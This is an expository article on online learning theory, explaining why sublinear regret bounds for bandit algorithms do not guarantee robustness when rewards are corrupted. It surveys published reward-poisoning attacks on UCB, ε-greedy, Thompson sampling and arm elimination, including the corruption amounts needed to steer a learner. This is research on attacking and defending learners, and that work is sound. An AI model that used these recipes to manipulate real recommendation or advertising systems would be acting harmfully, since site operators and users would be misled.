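# Why sublinear regret guarantees do not imply robustness to corrupted rewards in online learning

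## Regret, corrupted rewards and the guarantees known before 2018

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that make a long series of decisions and adjust them in light of earlier results. The usual measure of such an algorithm is its regret, which is the total reward the best single action would have earned minus the total the algorithm earned. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, written o(T). The average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero, and the algorithm is called a no-regret algorithm.

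A regret guarantee is a theorem about the rewards the algorithm observes, under the proof's assumptions about them. In practice, other people often influence those rewards. Competitors post fake reviews, and bots are programmed to click on advertisements or ignore them. An algorithm can have sublinear regret on the altered rewards and still settle on an action that is poor by the original ones. Some alterations break the proof's assumptions, so the theorem no longer applies. The possible harm depends mostly on whether the person altering the rewards acts before or after learning the algorithm's choice, and on how one counts the alterations.

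### The bandit problem and its regret

Suppose a website has ten advertisements and space for one. It picks an advertisement for each visitor and earns a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows the click rates in advance, and the site never learns how a visitor would have responded to the other nine. It has to divide its page views between the advertisement that looks best so far and others that might turn out better. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler facing a row of them must decide where to put the next coin. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives ad placement as a standard application, although Thompson had clinical trials in mind when he posed the problem in 1933.

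There are K actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner chooses one arm and receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the rewards of the other arms. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed probability distribution, and its rewards are drawn independently from that distribution. An arm's gap, written Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus that arm's mean reward. If a site's best advertisement has a click rate of 5% and another has 3%, the second has a gap of 0.02, and showing it 10,000 times loses about 200 clicks compared with showing the best one.

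Realised regret is the total reward of the arm that did best over the rounds actually played, minus the learner's total reward. Pseudo-regret is the expected total reward of the best fixed arm minus the learner's expected total reward. In stochastic problems, it equals the sum over all arms of the gap times the expected number of times the learner chooses the arm. Pseudo-regret is never larger than the expectation of realised regret, and it can be much smaller, because luck alone moves the realised totals by something like √T. For that reason Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use pseudo-regret for stochastic problems, where the best guarantees are of order log T.

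Pseudo-regret, the weaker measure, can hide bad outcomes when rewards change over time. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, describe a problem in which one arm gives higher rewards at first and a second arm gives higher rewards later. A learner that detects the change collects more reward than either arm would alone, so its regret is negative, but a learner that misses it may have large regret against the second arm. Pseudo-regret averages over these two cases, so it can be low even if the learner occasionally has very large regret.

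The other classical version of the problem, with adversarial rewards, does not assume that rewards come from probability distributions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine in every round, perhaps maliciously, and perhaps in response to the gambler's past play. If the learner follows a deterministic rule, the owner can compute its next choice, set that machine to pay nothing and set one of two designated machines to pay 1. After T rounds the learner has earned nothing, while the two designated machines have paid out T between them, so one of them has paid at least T/2. A learner that chooses at random, with probabilities it controls, can avoid this because the owner must set the payoffs before seeing the result of the draw.

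### Clean rewards, observed rewards and the adversary

Most real websites fall between the two classical versions, because their rewards are mostly random but somebody tampers with a few of them. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the standard model for this case. In each round, the learner first fixes its probabilities over the arms, and the environment then draws a clean reward for every arm. An adversary sees these rewards, the history and the learner's probabilities, and can replace the rewards with any others between 0 and 1. Finally, the learner draws an arm and sees its possibly corrupted reward. The paper's example is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly triggers an advertisement without clicking on it, so that the advertisement's click rate looks low and a competitor's advertisement gains.

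One can compute regret from the clean rewards or from the observed ones. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, argues that the right choice depends on the application. Regret should use the observed rewards if the corruption changes what actually happens, and the clean rewards if it changes only what the learner sees. Recommendation and advertising mostly fall into the second case, since the operator cares about genuine users, so the focus from here on is clean regret. Papers use different measures, which makes their bounds hard to compare. Lykouris and colleagues credit the learner with the observed rewards, whereas Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use clean means throughout. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*,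 mix the two, subtracting the learner's observed total from the best arm's clean total.

A weak adversary, such as the one in Lykouris and colleagues, knows the learner's probabilities but must commit to its corruption before the learner draws an arm. A strong adversary sees the chosen arm and its clean reward before deciding what the learner will observe. Yang and colleagues give the example of an attacker on a computer network who detects which path a sender has picked and floods that path with dummy packets to slow it down. Click fraud is arguably another example, because a bot that loads the page sees which advertisement came up before deciding whether to click, although Lykouris and colleagues use click fraud to motivate the weaker model.

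Yang and colleagues, and later Ito, call corruption "oblivious" in the weak case and "targeted" in the strong case. In the older bandit literature, however, an oblivious adversary fixes all the rewards before the first round. The weak adversary is not oblivious in that sense, because it can react to everything the learner did in earlier rounds. If the learner is deterministic, the weak adversary can predict its next choice with certainty, so the weak and strong adversaries are equivalent.

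There are two common measures of total corruption. C_max is the sum over all rounds of the largest alteration to any arm, while C_pull counts only alterations to the arm the learner chose in each round. C_pull is never larger than C_max and can be much smaller. Suppose the learner shows a certain advertisement with probability 1/100, and a weak adversary alters its reward by 1/2 in each of 10,000 rounds. Then C_max is 5,000, but the learner sees the alteration in only about 100 rounds, so C_pull is about 50. A strong adversary could produce the same observations by altering the reward in those rounds alone.

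### Three algorithms and what their guarantees assume

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, is the best-known algorithm for stochastic rewards. In each round, the learner adds a bonus of √(α ln t / 2n) to each arm's average observed reward and chooses the arm with the highest total. Here t is the current round, n is the number of times the learner has chosen the arm, and α is a parameter greater than 2. The learner may therefore choose an arm because its average reward is high or because it has been tried few times. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the pseudo-regret is at most the sum, over the suboptimal arms, of 2α ln T / Δ + α/(α − 2). With α = 3, a million rounds and a gap of 0.2, the bound is about 417 per suboptimal arm, which corresponds to roughly 2,100 page views.

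The proof shows where the independence assumption is needed. If UCB chooses a suboptimal arm in round t, at least one of three things must be true: the best arm's average plus bonus is below its true mean, the suboptimal arm's average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus, or the learner has chosen the suboptimal arm fewer than 2α ln T / Δ² times. The third can happen only that many times. The first two are rare because of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded draws is likely to stray from its mean. Each has probability at most 1/t^(α−1) in round t. Without independence, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, and the proof has no other way to bound these probabilities.

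Active arm elimination, also called successive elimination, achieves a guarantee of the same order with a cruder method. The learner pulls the arms in rotation and keeps an average reward for each, with a confidence interval whose half-width is of order √(log T / n) after n pulls. When one arm's interval lies entirely above another's, the learner permanently drops the lower arm. As Lykouris and colleagues explain, an arm with gap Δ is dropped after about log T / Δ² pulls, each adding Δ to the regret, so its total contribution is about log T / Δ. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the standard analysis, which assumes that every interval contains its arm's true mean throughout and shows that the remaining case contributes negligible regret. That case is unlikely, again because the rewards are independent.

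Exp3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) works without any assumption about distributions. The description below uses losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. In each round, the learner does the following.

1. It draws an arm from its current probabilities.
2. It divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm, and adds the result to a running total for the arm. The other arms' totals stay as they are.
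3. It gives each arm a new probability proportional to exp(−η × running total), where η is a small number called the learning rate.

The division in the second step corrects for the losses the learner does not observe. If the learner chooses an arm one time in twenty and the arm's loss is always 1, it records a loss of 20 in one round out of twenty and 0 in the rest, which averages to the true loss of 1. With η = √(2 ln K / KT), Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that pseudo-regret is at most √(2KT ln K) for every sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. This generality comes with slow learning. With ten arms and a million rounds, η is about 0.0007, so one arm must trail another by about 1,000 units of estimated loss before its odds relative to the other fall by half.

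With ten arms, nine of them with a gap of 0.2, the UCB regret bound is about 3,800 over a million rounds and the Exp3 bound is about 6,800. Over a hundred million rounds, the UCB bound rises to 5,000 and the Exp3 bound to 68,000. The difference is not just an artefact of loose analysis, since Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, point out that Exp3 in its original form has regret of order √T even on stochastic rewards. They also point out that UCB has linear regret on adversarial rewards. The blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019) links the two facts by explaining that an algorithm achieves log T regret by committing quickly to the arms that look good, and that this quick commitment makes it so sensitive to even a brief departure from independent rewards.

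### When a guarantee carries over to the clean rewards

Some algorithms, such as Exp3, have a regret bound R_T that holds for arbitrary rewards, provided the adversary fixes them before the learner draws its arm. If a weak adversary corrupts the rewards, the observed rewards are another arbitrary sequence, so regret measured on them is at most R_T. The only remaining step is to use this to bound regret on the clean rewards.

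Take the arm that is best by the clean rewards. Corruption changes its reward in any round by no more than the largest alteration in that round, so over the whole run its clean total exceeds its observed total by at most C_max. The same reasoning applies to the learner. Whatever arms it chose, its clean total falls short of its observed total by at most C_max. Therefore

clean regret = (best arm's clean total) − (learner's clean total)

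≤ (best arm's observed total + C_max) − (learner's observed total − C_max)

= observed regret against that arm + 2C_max

≤ R_T + 2C_max.

Taking expectations gives the same statement for pseudo-regret. The factor of 2 arises because an adversary can lower the best arm's reward and raise another's in the same round, while C_max counts the two changes only once.

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) proves this inequality for the experts problem, which is similar to the bandit problem except that the learner sees the rewards of all arms after each round. Ito notes that the inequality holds in both directions, so clean and observed regret never differ by more than 2C_max.

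With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, Exp3's bound of √(2KT ln K) is about 6,800. Suppose an adversary corrupts the rewards by a total of C_max = 1,000, enough to flip the click outcome in 1,000 page views. The bound on clean regret rises by at most 2,000, to about 8,800. If every suboptimal advertisement has a gap of at least 0.1, the site shows the best one in at least 91% of rounds on average, compared with 93% without corruption. A C_max of about 3,400 would double the original bound. Clean regret stays sublinear as long as C_max grows more slowly than T.

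Some additive increase in regret of this kind is unavoidable. Amir and colleagues give a two-arm example in which one arm always has loss 0 and the other always has loss 1, but the learner does not know which is which. For the first C rounds the adversary shows a loss of 0 for both, so the learner loses at least C/2 in expectation before the first informative round. The example uses the experts setting, where the learner sees more than it would in a bandit problem, so it applies to bandits as well. For a learner that starts with a bound of order √T, the simple inequality therefore already gives the right kind of dependence on C_max, but it cannot reduce the √T term to log T.

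UCB's logarithmic bound cannot be substituted for R_T because it assumes independent rewards with fixed means, and the observed rewards no longer satisfy that assumption. The step from observed to clean totals is sound for any learner, but UCB has no bound on observed regret to start from. If ten of an arm's first fifty rewards drop from 1 to 0, its average falls by 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality does not bound this error, because chance did not produce it. Later pulls would dilute the error, but UCB rarely pulls an arm that looks bad, and elimination algorithms never return to an arm they have dropped. Corrupting on the order of log T rewards is enough to defeat either algorithm.

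No useful regret bound for UCB covers all reward sequences, because UCB is deterministic and, as the rigged casino shows, a deterministic rule's regret can reach T/2. Much milder departures from independence can also cause almost linear regret. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, constructed environments where this happens to both UCB and Thompson sampling, another popular algorithm with logarithmic regret on stochastic rewards. The paper's theory includes environments in which the mean rewards of all arms rise and fall together while the gaps between them stay fixed, so the best arm never changes.

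The size of a regret bound is therefore a poor guide to whether it still holds under corruption. UCB also has a guarantee that does not depend on the gaps, of order √(KT ln T), which is only slightly worse than Exp3's. Gupta and colleagues consider the hard case in which every gap equals √(K/T), about 0.003 in the running example. There, UCB and Exp3 both come within logarithmic factors of the best possible regret, √(KT). With corruption, algorithms like UCB may suffer regret linear in T, while Exp3's regret grows by at most 2C_max.

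The guarantee also depends on the losses being fixed before the learner draws its arm. Exp3's estimate of a loss is right on average only because the loss does not depend on which arm is drawn. Ito remarks that when an adversary alters the loss after seeing the chosen arm, the identity linking the learner's expected loss to its probabilities can fail. The bound R_T then no longer holds, so the inequality guarantees nothing when only C_pull is known to be small.

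### Learners for both kinds of reward

By 2012 there was one algorithm with a low regret guarantee for independent (stochastic) rewards and another with a weaker guarantee that held for arbitrary rewards, so a user had to know which kind of rewards to expect. Bubeck and Slivkins asked whether a single algorithm could achieve regret polylogarithmic in T when the rewards are stochastic and of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when they are not. Their algorithm SAO, for Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal, starts by assuming that the rewards are stochastic and keeps testing that assumption.

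With two arms, the learner picks between them at random until one looks clearly better. From then on it mostly chooses that arm, but returns to the other in round t with probability proportional to 1/t. After every round it checks that the apparent difference between the arms is still in the range the first phase suggested, and that the plain average of each arm's rewards agrees with an Exp3-style weighted estimate of its mean. If any check fails, the learner treats the rewards as non-stochastic and switches permanently to a version of Exp3. The regret is of order (K/Δ) log² T for stochastic rewards and √(KT) log^1.5 T for adversarial ones, with a further factor of log K in both cases.

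Auer and Chiang lowered the regret bound for stochastic rewards to the optimal order of log T, while keeping pseudo-regret on adversarial rewards at about √T. Their algorithm, SAPO, eliminates arms that appear suboptimal and tests whether the rewards still look stochastic. Because it explores so little, its tests are weak, and each has a constant chance of a false alarm. SAPO therefore switches to an algorithm for adversarial rewards only after on the order of log T alarms.

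They also proved that very low stochastic regret limits a learner's protection against changing rewards. If a learner's stochastic pseudo-regret grows more slowly than log² T, it rarely tries an arm it believes to be bad, so there must be a long stretch of rounds in which it hardly tries that arm. Suppose the arm's mean jumps from 1/8 below the other arm's to 1/8 above it at the start of that stretch. With a probability that shrinks only slowly as T grows, the learner fails to detect the change, and its realised regret comes to nearly T. The construction needs a lasting change in the rewards, which is far more than a small amount of corruption. But an adversary with a small budget can also exploit how rarely a learner with low stochastic regret tries arms that seem bad.

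When rewards are random apart from a few corrupted ones, the adversarial guarantees of these algorithms still apply, because they hold for every sequence. The bound R_T + 2C_max therefore holds, and clean regret against a weak adversary stays of order √T plus the corruption, up to logarithmic factors. The logarithmic guarantee, however, holds only when the rewards are exactly stochastic. A burst of fake clicks in the first hour may trigger the switch to Exp3, which leaves the learner with only the adversarial guarantee for the rest of the run, even if all later rewards are uncorrupted. Gupta and colleagues criticize best-of-both-worlds algorithms in general for treating nearly stochastic problems as fully adversarial. Bubeck and Slivkins themselves listed rewards that are adversarial on a few short intervals and stochastic the rest of the time as a direction for future work.

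*One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (Seldin and Slivkins, 2014) introduced EXP3++, which adds a separate exploration rate for each arm to Exp3. This lets the learner detect and exploit gaps between the arms' mean rewards without an irreversible switch. EXP3++ had stochastic regret of order log³ T, which Seldin and Lugosi (2017) improved to log² T. It was also the only algorithm described here with a polylogarithmic guarantee under corruption. The guarantee holds as long as the contamination does not, on average, reduce the gap by more than half.

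Seldin and Slivkins define a moderately contaminated regime by limiting how many observations the adversary can alter. By any round t, it may have altered at most tΔ_a/4 observations of a suboptimal arm a with gap Δ_a, and at most tΔ_min/4 observations of the best arm, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. Each alteration changes a reward by at most 1, so the suboptimal arm's average over t rounds rises by at most Δ_a/4 and the best arm's falls by at most Δ_min/4, which leaves at least half of the gap between them.

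With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the adversary may alter 25,000 observations of each arm, far more than the budget of 1,000 in the earlier example. But the condition has to hold at every round, so it permits no alterations before round 40 and only two per arm by round 100. An adversary would have to alter a little over ten rewards to make the worse of two arms look better over the first hundred rounds. Gupta and colleagues call the regime very restrictive because it rules out virtually any corruption early in learning. Lykouris and colleagues likewise object that the condition excludes the attack to which fast learners are most vulnerable, since a saboteur will put faulty data at the very beginning, where a handful of alterations can reverse the order of two arms.

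## How a little corruption steers a learner with logarithmic regret (2018–2019)

While Lykouris and colleagues were designing learners that tolerate a weak adversary, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied how to attack learners in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*. They considered a strong adversary, who acts after seeing the learner's choice. They argue that large recommendation systems are open to such an attacker because separate components choose the arm, collect the reward and update the learner, and someone could alter the data as it passes between them. An attacker might use this to show readers of one political camp only the articles that reinforce their opinions, or to steer most patients in a clinical trial towards a particular treatment.

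The attacker picks a suboptimal target arm and succeeds if the learner pulls it in all but o(T) rounds. The attacker alters only the rewards of chosen arms, so C_pull measures the total corruption. Jun and colleagues showed that corruption of order log T is enough for the attack to succeed against two standard algorithms, even if the attacker does not know the arms' means. The argument is easiest to follow for an attacker who knows the means, a case they call the oracle attack.

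### The oracle attack

Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker reduces the reward by an amount fixed for that arm. This lowers the arm's mean to ε below the target's mean, where ε is a small positive number. The attacker doesn't change rewards from the target or from arms whose means are already that low.

The learner then faces an ordinary stochastic bandit problem, because subtracting a constant from independent draws gives independent draws with a lower mean. Every assumption behind the learner's guarantee still holds for the observed rewards. The target is now the best arm in this problem, so a learner with low regret will pull it almost all the time.

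Let R_T be the learner's bound on pseudo-regret in this altered problem. Each pull of a non-target arm adds at least ε to the observed pseudo-regret, so

expected number of non-target pulls ≤ R_T / ε.

The attacker pays only for those pulls. If A is the largest amount it subtracts from any arm, then

expected cost ≤ A × R_T / ε.

In all other rounds the learner pulls the target, whose gap on the clean rewards is Δ, so

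clean pseudo-regret ≥ Δ × (T − R_T / ε).

When the regret bound R_T is of order log T, an attacker can make the clean regret linear in T with total corruption of order log T. A better guarantee makes the learner easier to exploit, because a smaller R_T reduces the corruption needed and raises the clean regret.

Take two arms with Gaussian rewards, a best arm with mean 0.8 and a target with mean 0.5. The attacker subtracts 0.4 from the best arm's reward whenever the learner pulls it, so its observed mean is 0.4, which is ε = 0.1 below the target's. Suppose the learner's observed pseudo-regret over 1,000,000 rounds is 200. Then, on average, it pulls the best arm at most 2,000 times, and the attacker subtracts at most 800 in total. The learner pulls the target at least 998,000 times and loses 0.3 each time, so its clean regret is at least 299,400, compared with 300,000 for a learner that pulls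 the target in every round.

This is consistent with the inequality from the previous section, by which clean regret exceeds observed regret by at most 2C_max. The observed regret of 200 refers to a problem in which the best arm's reward is 0.4 lower in every round, including the rounds in which the learner did not pull it. C_max is therefore 400,000, and the inequality allows a clean regret of up to 800,200. The attacker changes the observed rewards by no more than 800 in total because it sees each choice and lowers the reward only when the learner pulls the best arm. A weak adversary would have to lower that arm's reward in every round, unless it could predict the learner's choices, as it can with a deterministic algorithm such as UCB.

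The attacker can choose ε to reduce the total alteration. A larger ε makes each alteration larger but leaves fewer pulls to alter, since the number of times UCB pulls an arm is roughly proportional to 1/gap². In the example, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 increases each alteration from 0.4 to 0.6 and cuts the number of pulls to about a ninth, so the total falls by a factor of six. If the attacker knows T in advance and can make alterations of any size, Jun and colleagues calculate that the best ε grows like √(log T), which reduces the total to order K√(log T). Raising the target's rewards instead would require far more total alteration, because the attacker would have to alter rewards in almost every round.

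An attacker who does not know the means could guess a single amount A and subtract it from the reward of every non-target arm. An arm's lead is the amount by which its mean exceeds the target's, or zero if the target's mean is higher. The constant attack succeeds exactly when A is greater than the largest lead. Jun and colleagues simulated it with a target arm of mean 0 and another arm of mean 1. Subtracting 1.2 made the learner pull the target in nearly every round, but subtracting 0.8 leaves the other arm 0.2 ahead, so the attack fails. A very large A would succeed but change the rewards more than necessary.

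### Attacks that estimate the means

The attacker sees every clean reward, so it can keep its own records and do better than guessing. Jun and colleagues showed how to use these records against ε-greedy, a simple algorithm that usually chooses the arm with the highest average observed reward. With a small probability that shrinks over time, typically in proportion to 1/t, the algorithm explores by choosing an arm at random. The attacker cannot influence these random choices, so the best it can do is make sure the target arm has the highest observed average in all the other rounds.

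When the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough to keep that arm's observed average at least 2β(N) below the target's average. Here N is the number of times the learner has pulled the target, and

β(N) = √((2σ²/N) × ln(π²KN²/3δ)),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards (the standard deviation, if they are Gaussian) and δ is the probability of failure the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clean average of every arm stays within β of its true mean throughout the run.

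The factor of 2 protects the attacker against random variation in the target's average, which keeps changing because the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. When the attacker alters another arm's reward, the target's average may be up to β(N) above its true mean. It may later drop below the true mean, but by no more than β(N), since β shrinks as pulls accumulate. The average can therefore fall by at most 2β(N), so the target stays ahead until the learner next pulls a non-target arm and the attacker can adjust again. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025, the required margin is about 0.67 after one pull of the target, 0.11 after a hundred and 0.014 after ten thousand.

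The learner now pulls non-target arms only when it explores, which happens about log T times for each arm. The attacker's total cost is of order

(sum of the leads) × log T + σK√(log T),

ignoring factors of log log T. For large T the first term dominates, so the attacker pays about as much as it would in the oracle attack. It has to know σ, but nothing about the means.

Jun and colleagues tested the attack on two Gaussian arms with means of 0.1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner explored with probability 1/t in round t. Over 10,000 rounds, it pulled the worse arm 6 times without the attack and 9,994 times under it. The attack makes the better arm look worse, so the better arm got only 6 pulls. The exploration probabilities add up to about ten, so whichever arm looks worse gets about five exploratory pulls in addition to its initial one.

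UCB needs a slightly different attack, because it also returns to arms with low averages if it has tried them only a few times. For unbounded rewards, Jun and colleagues use a version of UCB with a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n), where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled. The attacker keeps each non-target arm's observed average below the target's by 2β(N) plus a margin m. UCB then returns to such an arm only if its bonus is larger than m, so it pulls the arm at most 2 + 9σ² ln T / m² times. If m is about σ, the total corruption is of order log T × (the sum of the leads + σK).

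In simulations with two Gaussian arms and ten million rounds, UCB pulled the target arm in all but 2 rounds under attack, but pulled it only 156 times without the attack. Jun and colleagues noticed that most of the total alteration came near the beginning, when a large change lowered the better arm's average so much that UCB avoided that arm for a very long time. Such a change can be large enough that any operator who plotted the rewards would notice it. If the means are 0.1 and 0, σ and m are both 0.1, and δ is 0.05, the attacker has to subtract about 1.65, more than sixteen standard deviations, on the second pull of the better arm when the learner has pulled the target only once.

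If the attacker can alter rewards by any amount, the total alteration it needs grows more slowly than log T. Suppose the learner has pulled a non-target arm n times and the attacker wants to keep UCB away from it until round T. The attacker must lower the arm's average below the target's by roughly the size of the arm's bonus, 3σ√(ln T / n). Over n pulls, this takes a total alteration of roughly 3σ√(n ln T), plus n times the arm's lead over the target. Both terms are smallest when n is 1, so a few large alterations add up to less than many small ones. Jun and colleagues used this to reduce the total to order √(log T) when the attacker knows T, and left open whether it could do as well without knowing T.

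Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, showed that an attacker can steer UCB with total corruption of order √(log T), up to log log factors, if the margin grows exponentially with the number of times the learner has pulled the non-target arm. UCB then pulls each non-target arm only about ½ log log T times. A similar attack works against Thompson sampling, and Zuo proved that no attack on either algorithm can succeed with a lower order of corruption. The minimum for ε-greedy is of order log T, because random exploration keeps producing clean rewards from the better arm and the attacker has to offset every one.

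### Unknown algorithms and rewards between 0 and 1

The attacks on ε-greedy and UCB require the attacker to know which algorithm the learner is running. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed this requirement with adaptive attack by constant estimation (ACE). Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker estimates that arm's lead over the target arm from both arms' average rewards before corruption. The attacker adds β for each arm to allow for sampling error, then subtracts the result from the reward. With high probability, the amount subtracted exceeds the true lead every time. Liu and Shroff prove that if a learner's regret is of order log T with high probability, ACE makes it pull the target arm in all but o(T) rounds while changing the rewards by a total of order log T.

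For each pull, the bound on total corruption adds 4β(1) to the arm's lead. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this addition is about 1.25, more than the largest possible lead if all means lie between 0 and 1. In simulations over 100,000 rounds, ACE steered ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling to the target. It needed slightly more corruption than Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy and much more than their attack on UCB.

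The proof of the theorem has a weak point, because Liu and Shroff apply an argument for constant subtractions to ACE. In the oracle attack, the attacker subtracts the same amount from an arm every time, so the observed rewards remain independent draws from one distribution. ACE subtracts an amount that depends on past rewards and changes as the estimates improve. The observed rewards are then no longer independent or identically distributed, so a guarantee for stochastic rewards does not automatically apply to them.

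A cruder attack in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by replacing the reward with 0 whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm. The attacker needs to know neither the means nor the algorithm, and every observed reward stays between 0 and 1. The non-target arms always return 0, which is a fixed distribution, so the oracle argument applies with the target's mean in place of ε. Against UCB, the expected number of alterations is of order (K − 1) log T / μ², where μ is the target's mean. Liu and Shroff's conclusion about all learners with logarithmic regret therefore holds for rewards between 0 and 1, provided that the target's mean is above 0.

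The dependence on μ matters in practice. By the UCB bound from the previous section with α = 3, a target with a mean of 0.5 would limit every other arm to about 330 pulls over a million rounds. If the target is an advertisement with a click rate of 3%, the limit rises to about 92,000 page views for each competing advertisement. Nine competitors could then take up 829,000 of the million page views, so the attacker can count on success only over a much longer run. The attacker would not have to alter all those page views, because most visitors do not click. If a competing advertisement has a click rate of 5%, its 92,000 page views contain about 4,600 clicks to erase.

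Bounding the rewards also raises the minimum corruption an attacker needs. Rangi and colleagues proved that UCB keeps sublinear clean regret if the total corruption grows more slowly than log T. Their proof uses the fact that, for large enough t, UCB pulls each arm at least log(t/2) times in the first t rounds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, even an adversarial one. Their version of UCB adds a bonus of √(8 log t / n) to the average reward of an arm pulled n times. An arm with fewer than log t pulls has a bonus of more than 2.8, whereas the averages of two arms can differ by at most 1, so UCB soon pulls it again. An attacker therefore cannot keep UCB away from an arm with a few huge alterations, as is possible when rewards are unbounded. For rewards between 0 and 1, corruption of order log T is thus both sufficient and necessary to make UCB's regret linear.

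Liu and Shroff also considered a website that collects clicks during the day and updates its learner at night. Before the update, an attacker can edit any of the day's data. The attacker wants the smallest edit that makes the learner choose the target next, and standard optimisation software can find it. For ε-greedy, the edit must give the target the highest average reward, and for UCB the highest sum of average reward and bonus. For Thompson sampling, which chooses arms at random according to how likely each is to be best, the edit must make the learner choose the target with high probability.

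Liu and Shroff ran 1,000 trials, each with five arms and 1,000 rounds of data. The target arm had a mean of 0, and the other arms had random means between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. They measured the size of an edit as the square root of the sum of squared changes, divided by the square root of the sum of squared original rewards. This ratio stayed below 10% for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

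The edits can be this small partly because a bad arm has few entries in the data, so raising those few is enough to change its average. Similarly, *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026) finds that when an attacker plants false past data and the target arm's mean is close to the lowest possible reward, the smallest successful attack on UCB uses most of its corruption to raise the target's average.

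### Removing the best arm at the start

Lykouris and colleagues point out that a weak adversary can make active arm elimination permanently drop the best arm by corrupting only the first rounds, on the order of log T of them. The adversary does not need to see the learner's choices or intervene again after that.

Suppose there are two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.6, and T is 1,000,000. The algorithm gives each arm a confidence interval with half-width √(ln(2KT/δ)/n) after n pulls. With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 19.8. The adversary replaces every reward of the better arm with 0, so that arm's average is 0, while the other arm's average is close to 0.6. The algorithm drops the better arm as soon as the difference between the averages exceeds the sum of the two half-widths:

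0.6 > 2√(19.8/n), or n > 220.

The learner drops the better arm after about 220 pulls of each arm, or 440 rounds. If rewards are clicks, the adversary has erased about 198 clicks by then, since a tenth of the 220 visitors shown that arm would not have clicked anyway. The learner shows the worse arm for the rest of the run, and its clean regret is about 299,900.

Without corruption, the algorithm would need about 880 pulls of each arm to drop the worse one, because the true gap is only 0.3. The adversary can create a false gap of 0.6. The number of pulls needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so doubling the gap makes the algorithm drop the better arm after a quarter as many pulls.

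A weak adversary can do this because the algorithm pulls the arms in a fixed rotation, so the better arm's turns are easy to predict. Randomising the order would not help much, because the adversary could set the better arm's reward to 0 in each of the first 440 or so rounds, whichever arm the learner draws. The expected total corruption would only double, to about 400.

UCB, unlike elimination, never drops an arm for good, but it may take a very long time to return to one. In the same two-arm example, with a UCB bonus of √(1.5 ln t / n), which corresponds to α = 3, suppose the first 40 rewards of the better arm are zeros and all later rewards are clean. UCB then returns to that arm at around round 30,000 and usually recovers soon afterwards. With 50 zeros it returns at around round 230,000. With 57 zeros it does not return within a million rounds, and the clean regret is again close to 300,000,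 although the attacker has erased only about 51 clicks. The delay grows exponentially with the number of corrupted rewards because the bonus depends on the logarithm of t. Because of this sensitivity, *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) calls UCB-type algorithms "intrinsically brittle" once total corruption exceeds order log T.

### Why a learner with logarithmic regret corrects mistakes late

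Unlucky early rewards can have the same effect as early rewards corrupted by an attacker. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied algorithms whose expected regret, without an attacker, is as low as theory allows. For most continuous reward distributions, they found that the probability of regret above x is roughly 1/x, even when x is proportional to T. A run of a million rounds thus has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of linear regret. This most often happens when the best arm gives poor rewards in its first few pulls and the algorithm then rarely tries it again, while the other arms behave normally.

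Fan and Glynn show that doubling the amount of exploration in UCB lowers the probability of linear regret from about 1/T to 1/T² or less, but raises regret in an ordinary run. They also found that small errors in UCB's assumptions can make expected regret grow as a power of T. This can happen when UCB assumes Gaussian rewards with a certain variance and the best arm's true variance is larger. The power approaches 1 as the true variance increases.

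Lykouris and colleagues proved that the problem affects every learner, deterministic or randomised, whose pseudo-regret is at most c log T / Δ on every two-armed stochastic problem, for some constant c. For any such learner and any two exponents a < b between 0 and 1, there is a corruption level C between T^a and T^b, and a problem with C_max at most C, on which the learner's regret is at least proportional to C with a positive probability that does not shrink as T grows. Regret here means realised regret on the observed rewards.

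The proof adapts Auer and Chiang's construction, in which the learner fails to detect that an arm has improved. Lykouris and colleagues treat the long period after the improvement as clean and the shorter period before it as corrupted, so the adversary needs a much smaller budget than for a lasting change.

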